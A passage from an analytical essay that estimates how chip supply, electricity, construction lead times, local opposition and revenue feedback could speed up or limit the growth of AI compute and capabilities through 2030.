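The stock of compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising, because companies would still buy chips and the chips would still improve. If spending stayed at its 2026 level and no chips wore out, the stock's growth would slow gradually, from about 1.8-fold in 2027 to 1.6-fold in 2028 and 1.5-fold in 2029.

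### Chips, memory and electricity

The supply of chips limits how much compute money can buy. The price of an hour of chip time rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that demand was growing faster than supply. But manufacturers can sometimes raise output quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The number of chips rose about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a more powerful design.

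AI 2027 forecast that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year and that production would grow 1.65-fold. Together, these would increase the world's stock of compute about 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If additions to the stock keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will be nearer 137 million.

An AI chip also needs fast memory and fast connections to other chips, especially when running a model rather than training one. An Epoch AI index that includes both found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. In automated research, those agents would be the researchers. If the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold a year in the worked example, and experimental compute grew 2.6-fold, algorithmic efficiency would grow about 33-fold a year instead of 12-fold. But one year's figure may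 reflect a single good generation of hardware, and a shortage of memory could still limit how many chips manufacturers can make.

Electricity demand grows more slowly than compute because newer chips use less power for the same work. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's power capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, about 9.5-fold, while its compute rose 17-fold. Compute per watt therefore improved by about a third each year.

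If all the world's AI chips needed as much power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would take about 22 gigawatts. If the stock grew 2.6-fold and efficiency improved by a third each year, power demand would almost double annually, reaching about 600 gigawatts by the end of 2030. That is more than the average electricity use of the United States today. Even if the money were available, building that many power plants in time would be extremely difficult.

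### Construction time and local opposition

Edelman and Ho argue that compute growth will slow because larger projects take longer. Investors prefer to expand in stages and check the returns before paying for the next stage, so a delay in one stage also delays the decision to fund the next. Edelman and Ho estimate how long it takes to go from planning a project to using the result at different scales of investment.

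| What has to happen | A company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

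The essay's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, although another passage implies eight months and allows for four. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

OpenAI's spending has not slowed yet, and its plan to triple compute spending in 2026 is well above the 2.2-fold trend. This isn't strong evidence against the argument, because companies that rent chips can avoid much of the lead time as long as other users have chips to give up. Lead times should matter more once the leading companies use most of the existing chips.

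Lead times can also be shortened. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, though one to two years would be typical. But Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts, has an expected lead time of four to five years.

Local opposition can stop data-centre projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over three years. That is less than a tenth of one year's worldwide AI spending at the 2026 rate, so the effect on total compute has probably been small so far. But about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, so a wider backlash there would affect most of the supply.

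### How an older forecast has fared

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (delays in moving data during training). It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would be 400 times as large as Grok 4's. To reach that size in five years, training runs would have to grow 3.3-fold a year, the same rate at which the largest data centre has grown since 2024.

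The forecast therefore still looks achievable, but companies publish too little about recent runs to show whether they are on course. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a three-month run of that size would need about 4% of the chips in existence at the end of 2030. If spending stays flat after 2026, the run would need about 27%, which would be hard for any one company to obtain.

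Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also judged that growth in compute, investment and energy could continue to the end of the decade. It said that investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy could credibly slow this growth. By May 2026, Epoch AI placed more emphasis on financial limits, arguing that compute growth at the leading companies is not sustainable unless the world changes fundamentally.

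### What a slowdown would do to task horizons

Suppose compute growth falls from 3.3-fold a year to 1.5-fold, about what flat spending would produce by 2029. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues concluded, a four-month doubling time becomes

4 × ln 3.3 / ln 1.5 ≈ 12 months

Going from a 40-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours would then take about five and a half years instead of just under two. A leading company could postpone part of this slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Automated research could also reduce it for a while, because algorithmic efficiency would take years to adjust fully to slower compute growth.

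### When better AI pays for more chips

The supply of compute also depends on AI itself, because a better model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips to train a still better one. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. But Cunningham and colleagues say that outside investment has so far paid for most of what AI companies spend. Investors' expectations can therefore speed up or stop this loop before revenue does.

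Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition for self-sustaining progress to include this money. Better AI can improve the next model through better algorithms, revenue spent on training compute and data, and revenue spent on research compute. The strength of each route is a product of elasticities, and progress speeds itself up if the three strengths add up to more than 1. They assume that purchases of compute and data rise in proportion to revenue.

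They haven't estimated the extended condition, but published growth rates allow a rough attempt. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen about 15 points a year. If better models caused all the growth in revenue, each point raised revenue by about 7%. Using their earlier values for the other terms, giving compute two thirds of the weight in research, and leaving out data, the total is

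0.56 (algorithms) + 0.48 (training compute) + 0.32 (research compute) = 1.36

This total is above the threshold, although algorithms alone fall well short of it. But the total drops to 0.84 with the slope of 4 from Meta's model families instead of 6.5, or to 0.96 if the slope stays at 6.5 and only half the revenue growth is due to better models. The other half could come from customers who are only now adopting what existing models can do. Revenue could plausibly make progress self-sustaining for a time, but the evidence doesn't show that it has.

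An AI company's revenue can triple every year only while AI is a small part of the economy. AI's effect on total output has been far smaller than that revenue growth. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. If the index keeps rising at its present rate, the expected gain is less than 0.02% per index point.

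### Chip design and chip production

AI could also make compute cheaper or more plentiful. In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips, so each dollar buys more compute to run the AI that designs the next generation. In the production loop, AI and robots help build more chip factories and power plants. Forethought considers each loop more likely than software to sustain acceleration by itself, probably in part because building another factory doesn't require a new discovery.

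The feedback loops in chip design and production are slower than the one in algorithms. A better algorithm can run on existing chips, while a new chip design has to be manufactured and a new factory takes years to build. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the loops outside algorithmic progress may take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for algorithms.

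Davidson and colleagues work out when such loops together sustain acceleration. In their model, progress or automation in one area of research raises productivity in the others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6% and hardware research by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. Progress in either area alone would slow down, because 0.6 is below 1. But when both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so progress accelerates. (This 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of effects.) If better software didn't help hardware research, the largest eigenvalue would fall to 0.6 and progress would slow down. Acceleration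 here depends on effects in both directions, so even modest automation outside software can make a large difference.

The simulation by Davidson and colleagues described earlier reaches explosive growth within six years, and they find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. At today's speed, six years is barely enough time to build one new generation of advanced chip factories, so if the result depended on many more chips, factories would have to be built much faster. *GATE*'s economic model includes adjustment costs that slow investment, but Edelman and Ho point out that it doesn't represent construction delays very explicitly. They doubt its conclusion that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI today.

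The main objection is that productivity may not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments in AI. Basil Halperin, who co-wrote both the Davidson and the Cunningham papers, has named this objection in the title of a forthcoming paper, *Running out of GDP*. Once spending reaches the largest share of output that investors will accept, it can grow only as fast as the economy. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, the economy would then have to double every year for new compute to keep growing 2.6-fold a year.

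If spending on AI starts at 1% of world output and grows 70% a year, after six years it will equal about 24% of what the world produces now. Investors would keep paying for that long only if AI made the economy considerably larger well before the explosive growth in the simulation begins.
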